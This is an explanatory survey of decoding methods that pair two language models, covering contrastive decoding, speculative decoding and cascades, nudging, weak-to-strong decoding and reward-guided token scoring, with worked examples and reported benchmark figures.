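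The gains from contrastive decoding may not require a second model. *An Empirical Study On Contrastive Search And Contrastive Decoding* (Su and Xu, 2022) compared it with contrastive search, which uses one model and penalises tokens whose internal representations closely resemble those of earlier tokens. Annotators preferred contrastive search in 65% to 68.5% of comparisons. Su helped invent contrastive search, but the annotators came from an outside company.

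The results depend heavily on the amateur. Li and colleagues got the best text from the largest expert and the smallest amateur in a family. An amateur larger than the expert made the text worse. An amateur that predicts each word from only the previous two also made it worse, because its mistakes are unlike the expert's. The method also failed on summarisation, where even a small model's most probable output is good, so avoiding it gains little.

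O'Brien and Lewis applied contrastive decoding to reasoning, with the untuned LLaMA-65B as the expert. The table shows its accuracy with different amateurs on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths questions. Every row uses greedy decoding, and contrastive decoding uses a β of 0.5 and a cutoff of 0.1.

| Amateur | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 51.0 |
| 1.5B model | 56.8 |
| 7B model, 10% of the way through training | 57.0 |
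| 7B model, 23% of the way through training | 56.8 |
| 7B model, fully trained | 49.9 |
| The 65B model itself, prompted with wrong solutions | 52.0 |

Subtracting the fully trained 7B model made the expert slightly worse, but subtracting the same model from early in its training helped as much as subtracting the 1.5B one. So the amateur's size matters less than how much of the relevant skill it has already learned. Once the amateur can do much of the task itself, subtracting it also removes correct steps. Accuracy also depends on the strength of the subtraction, β. With the 1.5B amateur, it fell from 57.7% at a β of 0.25 to 44.6% at a β of 1.

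Contrastive decoding didn't help on every task. It lowered accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, from 72.2% to 69.9%, and it didn't improve results on harder competition maths. On GSM8K it helped only when the model wrote out its reasoning. O'Brien and Lewis also sorted the errors on 100 questions by hand and found more arithmetic slips with contrastive decoding, but fewer missing steps and misunderstandings. The total fell only from 54 errors to 52, too small a difference to say much about the cause. They found clearer evidence in a larger sample of solutions, where contrastive decoding reduced copying from the question.

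Researchers have since tried other amateurs. *Multi-Amateur Contrastive Decoding for Text Generation* (2025) uses several at once, arguing that no single weak model shows every kind of failure, and reports better text than the original method. *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (2026) subtracts the pre-trained version of a model from its post-trained version, to separate the ability to follow instructions from the knowledge both versions share. *LightReasoner* (2025) argues that the method needs a large gap in ability between the two models, and that running both at every step takes a lot of computation. The amount depends on the amateur, though, and O'Brien and Lewis estimate that their 1.5B model added only about 3%.

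### Controls from vision-language models

The strongest challenge to contrastive decoding comes from vision-language models, which answer questions about images and often mention objects that aren't there. A common remedy uses the formula with strength β but runs the same model twice, and the second run acts as the amateur because its input has been spoiled. Visual contrastive decoding adds random noise to the image, instruction contrastive decoding gives the model a misleading prompt, and self-introspective decoding keeps only the parts of the image that the model attends to least. The spoiled run is supposed to mention more objects that aren't there, which the subtraction should then remove.

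Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, tested the subtraction and the cutoff separately. They asked models whether an object was in an image, and the right answer was "yes" half the time. Under greedy decoding, the cutoff alone can't change the output, because the top token always passes it. Visual contrastive decoding raised the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5 7B from 87.1% to 88.6% on one set of questions and lowered it from 80.9% to 78.0% on another.

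This happened because contrastive decoding made the model more likely to answer "yes" in general. The model answered "no" more often when the image was noisy, so subtracting that run's logits favoured "yes". This helped on the first set, where the model had answered "yes" too rarely (39.2% of the time), and hurt on the second, where it had already answered "yes" too often (54.0%). Yin and colleagues then tried a rule that changes the answer to "yes" whenever the two probabilities are close. It reached 89.6% on the first set, better than contrastive decoding, even though it does not improve how the model processes the image.

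Under sampling, the cutoff alone has a large effect. In one example, the model gave the correct answer "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%, so plain sampling gets this wrong about one time in eleven. A cutoff of 0.1 removes any token with less than a tenth of the top token's probability, which here is 9.12%. That removes "yes", so sampling always produces the greedy answer. On a further set of questions, plain sampling scored 83.8%, the cutoff alone 85.4% and visual contrastive decoding 86.6%, so the cutoff accounts for somewhat more than half of the gain. On two harder sets, it accounts for nearly all of the gain. The cutoff alone scored 78.6% and 76.3%, and visual contrastive decoding scored 78.7% and 76.4%.

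Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) ran similar controls on image descriptions in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*. The table gives the percentage of descriptions that mention at least one object that isn't in the image. The methods that use a cutoff set it at 0.1.

| Decoding method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
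| Sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| Self-introspective decoding | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Sampling with the cutoff alone | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Greedy decoding, which needs no second run, did best on all three models. The cutoff alone beat both contrastive methods except on LLaVA, where self-introspective decoding was slightly better. Bendre and colleagues also tested LLaVA with the cutoff kept and the subtraction replaced by random numbers of similar size. This version scored 51.4% (lower is better), compared with 57.2% for visual contrastive decoding, and roughly tied with self-introspective decoding. It also beat the cutoff alone by two points, but that lead is probably chance, because random numbers shouldn't help and differences of that size mean little with 500 images per test.

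Despite these controls, the subtraction can still help in some methods. *CONCOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured its effect before any cutoff. It gave models 2,000 images, each with one real object and four absent ones to choose from, and checked whether the subtraction increased the real object's lead. For visual contrastive decoding on LLaVA-1.5-7B, it did so on only 41.6% of questions, and accuracy fell from 71.1% to 69.2%. A fourth method, attentional vision calibration, feeds the amateur only the parts of the image that draw unusually high attention. Its subtraction increased the real object's lead on 98.3% of questions and raised accuracy to 83.1%. Tripling the subtraction's strength raised accuracy to 87.2% with attentional vision calibration but lowered it to 63.3% with visual contrastive decoding.

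Part of the improvement may still come from sampling more like greedy decoding. If an amateur gives every token the same probability, the formula multiplies the expert's logits by 1 + β. At β = 1 this is the same as halving the temperature, which makes the top token more likely. A nearly uninformative amateur can therefore make sampling more accurate without a cutoff and without correcting any specific error. Chen and colleagues compare sampled answers with each other, so we can't tell from their accuracy figures whether a gain comes from this effect or from a real correction. The benefit also varies between models. Instruction contrastive decoding raised accuracy on LLaVA-1.5-7B to 77.5%, but reduced it on InstructBLIP-Vicuna-13B from 21.8% to 12.8%.

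### What carries over to text

Most of these vision methods contrast a model with itself on an altered input, whereas Li and colleagues and O'Brien and Lewis mainly used a separate, smaller model. The shift towards "yes" comes from degrading an image and then asking a yes-or-no question, so two-model text decoding has no direct counterpart. The point about the cutoff applies more broadly, because both text methods use the same rule.

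In open-ended writing, moving closer to greedy decoding can't explain the gains, because greedy text is extremely repetitive. Li and colleagues also compared their method with nucleus sampling and other ways of excluding unlikely tokens, but they didn't test their own cutoff without the subtraction. Evidence from min-p, a sampling method that uses only this kind of cutoff, suggests that the cutoff alone would not have achieved much. *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025) re-examined the human ratings behind claims for min-p and found a significant advantage in only one of 12 comparisons after correcting for the number of tests. It also tested nine small models on GSM8K at many settings and found that, with equal tuning for each method, min-p was no better overall than other ways of sampling. A cutoff can improve on careless sampling, as it did in the vision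 studies, but it seems to add little once the alternatives are well tuned.

The maths results are stronger evidence that the subtraction itself helps. O'Brien and Lewis used greedy decoding both with and without it, and neither a cutoff nor a lower temperature can change which token ranks first. The rise from 51.0% to 56.8% must therefore come from the subtraction. Subtracting a fully trained 7B amateur slightly lowered the score, so not every amateur helps.

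O'Brien and Lewis also tested the cutoff alone when sampling. With one sampled solution per question, it raised accuracy, as it did for images. When they sampled several solutions and took the most common answer, the cutoff alone brought no significant improvement, but the full method raised accuracy from 68.0% to 74.0% with 20 solutions per question. All of this evidence is from 2023 and comes almost entirely from untuned models of one family. O'Brien and Lewis left open whether larger, tuned models would benefit.

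*LoopCD* (Yu, So and Park, 2026) is a more recent test on text that includes both greedy and noise controls, though it again contrasts a model with itself. It used looped language models, which pass their internal state through the same layers many times before choosing a token. The amateur was the prediction from an early pass, and the expert was the prediction from the last. In the noise control, the amateur was the last pass with random noise added.

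| Test | Model | Greedy | Noise as amateur | Early pass as amateur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Huginn | 33.2 | 33.4 | 36.6 |
| GSM8K | Ouro-1.4B | 78.7 | 77.0 | 81.1 |
| Python functions | Huginn | 24.4 | 23.8 | 30.5 |
| Python functions | Ouro-1.4B | 69.5 | 72.0 | 74.4 |

Noise could not replace a meaningful amateur here, although it could in Bendre and colleagues' study. The exception was Ouro's Python functions, where noise gave about half the gain. Yu and colleagues report each method at its best setting, so the gains may be somewhat smaller in ordinary use.

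Huginn makes 32 passes, and predictions from the eighth worked best as the amateur. Using the 20th pass instead gave 32.9% on GSM8K, slightly below greedy decoding. This fits O'Brien and Lewis's finding that an amateur can be too strong.

Much of the gain came from a small share of tokens. Yu and colleagues identified tokens where the model became confident early and then wavered, many of them numbers, operators and words that begin a new step. Applying the subtraction only to these tokens, about 11% of the total, produced 2.5 of the 3.2 points gained on GSM8K at that setting. *Thinking by Subtraction* (2026) builds such targeting into its method by applying the contrast only where the generator's confidence is low.

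## When does speculative decoding steer the text, and when does it only save time?

Unlike proxy-tuning and contrastive decoding, speculative decoding uses a second model to make generation faster. Leviathan and colleagues started from the fact that a large model spends much of its time moving weights from memory to the processor. Scoring several tokens of existing text therefore takes about as long as producing one new token, and speculative decoding takes advantage of this.

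Each round has four steps:

1. The small, fast draft model writes a few tokens, typically three to seven, one after another.
2. In a single pass, the large target model computes its own distribution for each of those positions and for the position after them.
3. Working from left to right, the procedure accepts each drafted token v with probability min(1, p(v)/q(v)), where p is the target model's distribution and q is the draft model's.
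4. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft, which continued from a token that is no longer in the text. It then draws a replacement from the residual distribution, which is proportional to max(0, p(v) − q(v)). If it accepts the whole draft, it draws one more token from p.

Every pass of the target model adds at least one token, so the method never needs more passes than ordinary generation.

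### Why the exact rule gives the draft model no influence

A token v can enter the text in two ways. The draft model can propose it and the procedure can accept it, which happens with probability

q(v) · min(1, p(v)/q(v)) = min(p(v), q(v)).

Otherwise, the procedure can reject the drafted token and draw v as the replacement. The overall chance of a rejection is 1 − Σ min(p(w), q(w)). Since p sums to 1, this equals Σ max(0, p(w) − q(w)), which is also the number that scales the residual distribution to sum to 1. The two cancel, so the second route contributes max(0, p(v) − q(v)). Adding the routes gives

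min(p(v), q(v)) + max(0, p(v) − q(v)) = p(v).

This holds at every position and after every prefix, so whole passages also follow the target model's distribution. In the four-token example, suppose the small tuned model drafts for the generator:

| Token | Draft model | Target model | Chance of acceptance | From accepted drafts | From replacements | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
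| B | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |

The procedure accepts 60% of the drafted tokens. Every replacement is A, the only token to which the draft model gives less probability than the generator does. The draft model gives B by far the highest probability, but the output follows the generator's distribution exactly.

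The acceptance rate, Σ min(p(v), q(v)), measures how much the two distributions overlap and affects only the speed. If the rate were 60% throughout, four-token drafts would yield an average of 2.3 tokens per pass of the target model. In Leviathan and colleagues' translation test, a draft model with 77 million parameters had 62% of its tokens accepted and made an 11B model 2.6 times as fast. A draft model ten times larger raised acceptance to 71%, but the speed-up fell to 1.4 times because drafting took longer. Even a lookup table that predicts each token from the previous one made the large model 1.25 times as fast.

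Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling*, independently developed the same rule and made Chinchilla, a 70B model, 1.9 to 2.5 times as fast. Its scores barely changed, as expected from the proof. On writing Python functions, for example, it scored 47.0% with the method and 45.1% without it. Individual outputs can still differ, because computers round numbers and a single different token can change the rest of the text.

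The exact method therefore can't blend two models. The reference model has no influence on the text if it is the draft model. If it is the target model instead, it alone determines the text, and the generator only saves time.

The guarantee depends on every detail of the rule, including the residual distribution. According to *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models* (Valluri, Nguyen and Grover, 2026), many systems use an approximate version that draws the replacement from the target model's ordinary distribution. In the example, this changes the output probabilities to 0.30 for A, 0.42 for B, 0.21 for C and 0.07 for D. The draft model's top token, B, is now the most likely output, even though the acceptance test hasn't changed.

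### Looser acceptance rules

Leviathan and colleagues also describe a deliberately inexact version with a lenience setting l between 0 and 1. It multiplies the draft model's probability q(v) by l before comparing it with the target model's p(v), so it accepts a drafted token with probability min(1, p(v)/(l · q(v))). A token can then be at most 1/l times as likely as under the target model, but there is no matching lower limit.

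With a lenience of 0.5, the procedure accepts every draft in the four-token example, because the generator gives each token at least half the probability that the small tuned model does. The output therefore follows the small model's distribution. B's probability doubles from 0.30 to 0.60, the most this lenience allows, while A's falls from 0.50 to 0.10. The limit on increases can keep a very rare token rare, but it can't stop the small model from making a token the generator favours much less likely.

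In the translation test, a lenience of 0.5 increased the speed-up from 2.5 to 3.1 times, and a lenience of 0.1 increased it to 5 times. But accepting more drafts doesn't always produce a faster answer, because the answer may be longer. *Acceptance Is Not Speed* (2026) found that lossy methods, which relax the exact rule to accept more drafts, consistently produce longer outputs than exact ones.

Greedy decoding has its own versions of both rules. The exact rule accepts a drafted token only if it is the target model's top choice. A common relaxation accepts any token whose target probability is above a set fraction of the top token's. This uses the plausibility cutoff from contrastive decoding as an acceptance test. With a fraction of one half, the small tuned model would propose B and the relaxed rule would accept it, because B's target probability of 0.30 is more than half of A's 0.50. The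 target model alone would have written A. *When Is a Draft Accepted?* (Sharma, 2026) lists relaxations of this kind in TensorRT-LLM and SGLang, two popular programs for running language models.

A draft model with weak safety training could therefore change what users receive, even though the operator only wanted more speed. *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (2026) notes that earlier research had not treated speculative decoding as a control on behaviour or tested whether a draft model's safety training, good or bad, carries over into the accepted text.

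### Speculative cascades

A cascade saves computation by letting a small model handle easy cases and passing hard ones to a large model. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2024) combine cascades with drafting in *Faster Cascades via Speculative Decoding*. They note that the proof works for any distribution π computable from the two models' probabilities. If π replaces p in both the acceptance test and the residual, the output follows π exactly.

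Speculative decoding is therefore a fast way to sample from a distribution π, and whether it steers the text depends on the choice of π. Setting π to the target model's distribution gives the exact method, and setting it to one particular mixture gives the lenient method. One could also set π to the average or the normalised geometric mean of the two models' distributions.

Narasimhan and colleagues test one rule that follows the draft model unless the target model's top probability is higher by more than a set margin. In the four-token example, the draft model is more confident (0.60 against 0.50), so the rule follows it. The rule relies on confidence whether or not it is justified, so it needs well-calibrated models.

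Their most successful rule tests individual tokens: it keeps a drafted token if the target model gives it at least a set fraction of the top token's probability, and otherwise draws a new token from the target model. With a fraction of one half, only A and B pass. The draft model proposes C or D 30% of the time, and the rule then draws from the target model instead. The resulting output probabilities are 0.25 for A, 0.69 for B, 0.045 for C and 0.015 for D. The target model determines which drafted tokens are acceptable, but the draft model's probabilities largely determine which of those tokens appears in the output.

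Narasimhan and colleagues tested this rule on English-to-German translation, with a 77M model drafting for an 800M one. The rule matched the larger model's quality at 1.85 times its speed, versus 1.61 times for lenient speculative decoding. When both methods could take as long as the larger model, the rule scored up to 22.5 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, versus 17.3 for lenient decoding. These figures are for sampling at a temperature of 1, which often picks unlikely tokens, and the rule's advantage over the other cascade rules shrank at lower temperatures. Part of the gain probably comes from filtering out unlikely tokens, as it did with the cutoff in vision-language models. With a 2B Gemma model drafting for a 27B one, the rule matched the 27B model's quality with fewer rejections than the other methods on seven of eight tests, and often exceeded that quality.

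### Using an aligned draft model

Cascades use the draft model mainly to save time. In *Reward-Shifted Speculative Sampling Is An Efficient Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Aligner*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) use it to change the target model's behaviour. They train a small draft model on human preferences without retraining the target model. Under the exact rule, this only slows generation. Preference training cut the acceptance rate of a 125M draft model from 33% to 8% because the target model's distribution had not changed to match.

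Their method, reward-shifted speculative sampling, draws drafts from the preference-trained model but tests them against its earlier version. It accepts a token with probability

min(1, p_target(v) / p_before(v)),

where p_before is the draft model's distribution before preference training. A token that became more likely through the training is therefore no harder to accept. After a rejection, the replacement comes from a distribution proportional to max(0, p_after(v) · (p_target(v)/p_before(v) − 1)). The aim is to sample from the target model's distribution multiplied by p_after/p_before. This is the proxy-tuning formula, so neither model has the last word.

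The procedure doesn't quite achieve this. The proof assumes that the products sum to 1 for each generated token, which they generally don't. In the four-token example, they add up to 0.875. The procedure outputs 0.25 for A, 0.45 for B, 0.25 for C and 0.05 for D, whereas proxy-tuning gives 0.14, 0.51, 0.29 and 0.06. Dividing the products by their sum and then using Narasimhan and colleagues' general rule would remove the error.

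Li, Wu and colleagues scored the answers with a reward model, a network trained to predict human preferences. The table compares their method with the generator alone, with exact speculative decoding, and with picking the best of several complete answers (ten for Llama, five for the others).

| Generator | Alone | Exact speculative decoding | Reward-shifted | Best of several answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
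| OPT-6.7B | 3.21 | 2.00 | 3.88 | 3.28 |
| OPT-13B | 3.13 | 3.85 | 4.06 | 3.49 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.63 | 5.74 | 6.14 | 6.37 |

Reward-shifted sampling scored higher than the generator alone in all three cases. It took about 40% to 65% longer, but at most a third of the time needed to generate several answers.

The first two columns of scores should be almost equal, since exact speculative decoding has the same output distribution as the generator. For the OPT models they differ by 1.21 and 0.72, which is as large as most of the reported gains. Either the scores from these single runs are very noisy or the implementation wasn't exact. Preference training also lowered the OPT draft models' own scores, from 3.55 to 3.18 and from 3.59 to 3.45, so transferring that training is unlikely to explain the generators' higher scores. The acceptance rule is a useful idea, but these results are weak evidence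 that it works.

*Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (2025) measures how often a small, safety-trained model's tokens match those of a combination of the small and large models. It treats this acceptance rate as a sign of whether the user is attempting a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around safety training, and uses it to switch between decoding rules that favour safety and rules that favour usefulness. *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs* uses a small model's drafts when choosing among candidate passages.

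### Nudging

*Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) pairs a large untuned generator with a small model trained to follow instructions. The large model writes most of the text. When its top token's probability falls below a threshold, usually 0.3 or 0.4, the small model supplies one word and the large model continues. Switching at whole words lets the two models use different vocabularies. The small model also determines when the answer ends.

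The method relies on untuned models having low confidence at the points where instruction training would change their choice. Fei and colleagues tested this by having tuned models write answers and checking how highly the untuned versions ranked each token. The untuned model's top probability was below 0.5 at only 11% of positions, but these included over 80% of the positions where the tuned model's choice was outside the untuned model's top three. Most of the words the small model supplies are openings, list markers and transitions. A phrase like "let's solve this problem step by step" can lead the generator to work through a question instead of guessing.

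The table gives average scores on 11 tests of maths, reasoning and knowledge, with no worked examples in the prompts.

| Generator and small model | Generator alone | Small model alone | Nudging | Generator tuned directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 70B and 7B | 33.8 | 42.5 | 57.9 | 56.7 |
| Gemma 2, 27B and 2B | 12.4 | 55.7 | 70.3 | 74.4 |
| OLMo, 7B and 1B | 28.9 | 31.3 | 40.8 | 39.2 |

With Nudging, about 10% of the words came from the small model. On a smaller sample of questions, it beat proxy-tuning by 5 to 10 points in all three model families. With stored intermediate results, it slowed the 70B model by only 13%. It also worked when the two models came from different families. A 7B Llama 2 chat model, which scored 25.5% on GSM8K alone, raised the untuned 27B Gemma model's score from 6.7% to 65.3%.

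Gemma's 6.7% score greatly understates its ability. *Well Begun is Half Done* (Song, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same untuned model scored 82.6% on GSM8K when its prompt included four worked examples, compared with 74.6% when nudged by the 2B Gemma model. Much of the improvement therefore comes from getting the generator to answer in a suitable form. This fits Fei and colleagues' finding that enlarging the small model hardly helped, while enlarging the generator helped a lot.

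Nudging keeps the generator's token whenever the generator's top probability is above a threshold. In the four-token example, that probability is 0.50, so with a threshold of 0.4 the generator writes A, even though the small tuned model gives A only a 10% chance. Nudging can therefore guide the generator when it is uncertain, but can't correct it when it is confidently wrong or harmful.

### Letting the small model write the opening

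In Song and colleagues' own method, weak-to-strong decoding, a small tuned model drafts only the beginning of the answer. They found that untuned models rarely begin an answer well, but continue well-written openings much more easily. The large generator scores the draft and takes over at the first point where the geometric mean of its probabilities for the last six drafted tokens reaches 0.8. One very unlikely token can therefore delay the switch. The draft can be up to 512 tokens long.

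Song and colleagues trained a 3B draft model on preferences for helpful, harmless and honest answers. The table gives its results with the untuned 70B Llama 3.1 model. The first row is the length-adjusted percentage of answers that a judge preferred to GPT-4's.

| Test | 70B generator alone | 3B draft model alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (AlpacaEval 2) | 2.5 | 43.8 | 23.7 |
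| Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | 82.3 | 77.3 | 82.5 |
| Writing Python functions | 51.8 | 49.4 | 53.0 |

The method beat six other ways of improving an untuned model on AlpacaEval 2, none of which scored above 10%, and added almost no time per token. However, handing over to the generator lowered the score by about 20 points compared with using the small model alone. Stricter settings, which keep the small model writing for longer, improved the score. The benefit of combining the models is that the generator keeps its skill at maths and code.

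The draft model's skill at these tasks mostly doesn't transfer to the generator. When the same draft model wrote openings for an untuned 2B Gemma model, Gemma's GSM8K score rose only from 33.6% to 39.1%, far below the draft model's 77.3%. The generator tends to take over early on maths problems, so it does most of the reasoning.

The combined system also gave much safer answers. A reward model scored its responses above reference answers on 98.5% of prompts about harmful topics, compared with 47.7% for the 70B model alone. But this safety depends on the generator continuing in the direction the opening sets, because the small model can't correct the rest of the answer after the switch.

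## How can a score for the next token reflect the quality of the whole answer?

Unlike weak-to-strong decoding, guided decoding keeps a second model involved throughout the answer. At each step, this model gives every candidate token v a score g(v), and the rule multiplies the generator's probability for v by the exponential of that score:

p_new(v) ∝ p_gen(v) · exp(w · g(v)).

Here w sets the strength, and ∝ means that the results are then rescaled to sum to 1. Proxy-tuning fits this pattern, with the log-probability ratio between the two small models as the score.

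People usually care about qualities of the finished answer, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, but a half-written sentence often gives little clue to how it will end. Guided decoding therefore has to turn judgements of complete answers into scores for single tokens.

### Why tilting each token differs from tilting whole answers

The ideal result is the tilted distribution from the theory behind proxy-tuning, which multiplies the generator's probability for each complete answer by the exponential of that answer's reward. Suppose an answer has two tokens, and the first is X or Y with probability 0.5 each. The ending is good with probability 0.1 after X and 0.5 after Y. Answers with good endings have a reward of log 3, about 1.10, and the rest have a reward of 0, so good answers get a weight of 3 and bad ones a weight of 1.

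| Answer | Generator | Weight | Product | Tilted distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, good ending | 0.05 | 3 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| X, bad ending | 0.45 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Y, good ending | 0.25 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| Y, bad ending | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.16 |

Tilting raises the share of good endings from 30% to 56%, partly because Y becomes more likely as the first token (0.625 instead of 0.5).

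Now suppose the score affects only the last step. X and Y keep their probabilities of 0.5. The chance of a good ending rises from 0.1 to 0.25 after X and from 0.5 to 0.75 after Y, so the overall chance is 50%. The score doesn't make Y more likely, even though Y leads to good endings more often, because it applies only after the choice between X and Y.

To get the first token right, the rule would have to multiply each candidate's probability by the average weight of the answers that could follow it. This average is 1.2 for X (0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1) and 2.0 for Y, which gives exactly 0.375 and 0.625. For real text, the average covers every possible continuation, and their number grows exponentially with length. *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives this as the reason exact sampling is infeasible.

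The mismatch matters when setting a limit on harm. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) subtracts a penalty for harmful content from the reward and chooses the penalty's size so that average harm stays within a set limit. This calculation holds for the distribution over whole answers, but using the same penalty to score single tokens is only a heuristic.

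### Scoring partial answers with a reward model for whole ones

The simplest source of a score is an ordinary reward model, which learns from pairs of complete answers to give a higher score to the one people preferred. *ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) applies such a model to unfinished text. At each step, it appends each of the generator's ten most probable tokens to the prefix and runs the reward model on all ten results. It then adds w times the reward to the generator's own score for each token and picks the token with the highest total.

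With a 7B Llama generator, this raised the average reward by 19.6% over greedy decoding. The same reward model guided and graded the text, so some increase was to be expected. GPT-4, a more independent judge, rated the guided answers at least as good in 64% of comparisons. Raising w helped only up to a point, after which the reward fell and the text became less coherent.

Rashid and colleagues proved that a reward model trained only on complete answers can give partial answers any scores. The score of a prefix is the sum of the rewards for its tokens. Training compares only the totals for complete answers, so the loss is the same however a total is divided among the tokens. For example, the model could give the whole total to the last token and 0 to every other token. A generator guided by that model would write exactly as it does without guidance until the final token. This is the case that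 gives 50% in the two-token example.

The theorem describes only what training allows. A real network uses the same weights for prefixes and complete answers, so its partial scores may still be informative. To check, Rashid and colleagues asked two people to pick the more promising summary in each of a set of pairs, some of them cut short. The reward model's scores matched their choices 80% of the time for complete summaries, but only 43% to 50% of the time for shortened ones, which is no better than chance. This is weak evidence because there were only ten pairs at each length, and people may also find it hard to judge an incomplete summary.

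They fix this by training the reward model on prefixes too. They cut both answers in a pair to the same length and label the beginning of the preferred answer as better. Some labels can be wrong, because a good answer may start badly. But with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the difference between two prefixes' scores would give the probability that the full answer continuing the first is preferred to the one continuing the second. The score then measures how promising a prefix is if it continues like the answers in the training data, which may differ from what the generator would write.

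Even a perfect model of this kind doesn't reproduce whole-answer tilting. Rashid and colleagues show that the resulting token probabilities are proportional to a ratio of two different tilted distributions, one over prefixes that include the new token and one over prefixes that stop just before it. They accept this mismatch to keep the method fast enough to use.

### Predicting the final reward

In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) train a network to predict the final reward from a prefix. The network learns to estimate the value function, which is the average reward the finished answer would get if the generator continued alone.

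In the two-token example, the value is 0.11 after X and 0.55 after Y. The exponentials are 1.12 and 1.73, so the probability of Y rises to 0.61. Using the reward at the last step then gives 55% good endings, close to the ideal 56%. The shortfall arises because this method averages the rewards and then takes the exponential, while the exact rule averages the exponentials. The gap can be larger when rewards vary more, for example when a few rare continuations are extremely good.

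Mudgal and colleagues prove that their rule is optimal for a slightly different aim, which balances the expected reward against the KL divergence from the generator separately at each token. They train the network in two ways:

- **From the generator's own answers.** They sample complete answers and train the network to predict the final reward from every prefix. Any single answer is a noisy guide to what usually follows a prefix, but over many answers the predictions approach the average.
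- **From existing answers.** They train the value of each prefix to match the average value one token later, weighted by the generator's probabilities. The actual reward enters at the end of the answer, and training gradually carries it back to earlier tokens.

Token-by-token guidance balanced reward and drift better than direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the generator itself on preferences, when the reward was the length of the answer. It was little better than such training when the reward was helpfulness and harmlessness. The value networks agreed with human preferences on only 63% of test pairs, compared with 71% for the reward model whose scores they were trained to predict.

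A value function is specific to one generator, so Rashid and colleagues argue that each new generator needs a newly trained network. However, Mudgal and colleagues found that a network trained for the smallest PaLM 2 model also worked well with two larger models in that family.

Rashid and colleagues compared controlled decoding with ARGS and with their own reward model trained on prefixes. The table gives average scores from a separate reward model over 100 prompts per task.

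| Task | Generator alone | ARGS | Controlled decoding | Reward model trained on prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising forum posts | −0.11 | 1.57 | 0.32 | 2.36 |
| Helpful and harmless dialogue | −1.42 | −0.97 | −1.08 | −0.88 |
| General instructions | −0.18 | 0.01 | −0.04 | 0.21 |

Training on prefixes clearly helped with summaries, but its lead over ARGS in dialogue could easily be chance. Controlled decoding did worse than ARGS on summaries, even though its score has a better theoretical basis. Evidently, a better basis for the score is not enough if the network's estimates of it are noisy.

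Scoring ten candidates for every token also takes time. In the dialogue test, the reward model was about one-twentieth the size of the 7B generator and added roughly half the generator's computation. In the summary test, the two models were closer in size, and the reward model added more than four times the generator's computation.

### Using token probabilities as the reward

*GenARM* avoids scoring candidates one at a time by using a language model as the reward model. The reward for an answer is its log-probability under this model, which is a sum of token log-probabilities. One pass therefore gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the rule becomes

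p_new(v) ∝ p_gen(v) · p_r(v)^(1/β),

where p_r is the reward model's distribution and a lower β strengthens the guidance. Training uses ordinary preference pairs and raises the log-probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Unlike proxy-tuning, the rule doesn't divide by an untuned model's probabilities.

Requiring the reward to be a log-probability looks like a serious restriction, but *GenARM* proves that it costs nothing in principle. Given any reward r(y), define

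p_r(y) = exp(r(y)) / Σ exp(r(z)),

where the sum runs over all possible answers. The logarithm of p_r(y) differs from r(y) only by a constant for each prompt, and the constant disappears when the tilted probabilities are rescaled. A reward model of this form can therefore represent any whole-answer distribution that an ordinary reward model can.

The theorem applies to tilting whole answers, though, while GenARM samples one token at a time. In the two-token example, the exact p_r gives each good answer a probability of 3/8 and each bad answer 1/8. X and Y then have equal probability under p_r, so the rule doesn't favour either. It improves only the endings, and 50% of the answers are good, no better than with a reward model that gives no score until the last token. This happens because p_r doesn't account for how likely the generator is to write each ending.

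A perfectly tuned copy of the generator would avoid this error. It would give X and Y probabilities of 0.375 and 0.625, and dividing these by the untuned model's 0.5 for each gives the right correction. GenARM's reward models start as fine-tuned language models and receive only limited further training, so they may stay closer to such a copy than to the exact p_r.

The method works well in tests. On 300 prompts from the dataset that Khanov and colleagues used, GPT-4 preferred GenARM's answers in 65% of comparisons with ARGS and preferred ARGS's answers in 26%. Against DPO, GenARM won 48% and lost 45%. It also beat Transfer-Q, which writes a short continuation for each of ten candidate tokens before scoring it. Transfer-Q needed 131 seconds to write 128 tokens, and GenARM needed 7.

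A small reward model can guide a much larger generator. With a 7B reward model, *GenARM* closed more than 70% of the gap between a 70B Tulu 2 model and its DPO-trained version. Several reward models can also be combined, each with its own exponent. *GenARM* uses one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, so an operator can change the balance by adjusting the exponents, without retraining. *PARM* and *UniARM* (2026) keep the same form of reward but aim to handle several objectives with a single reward model.

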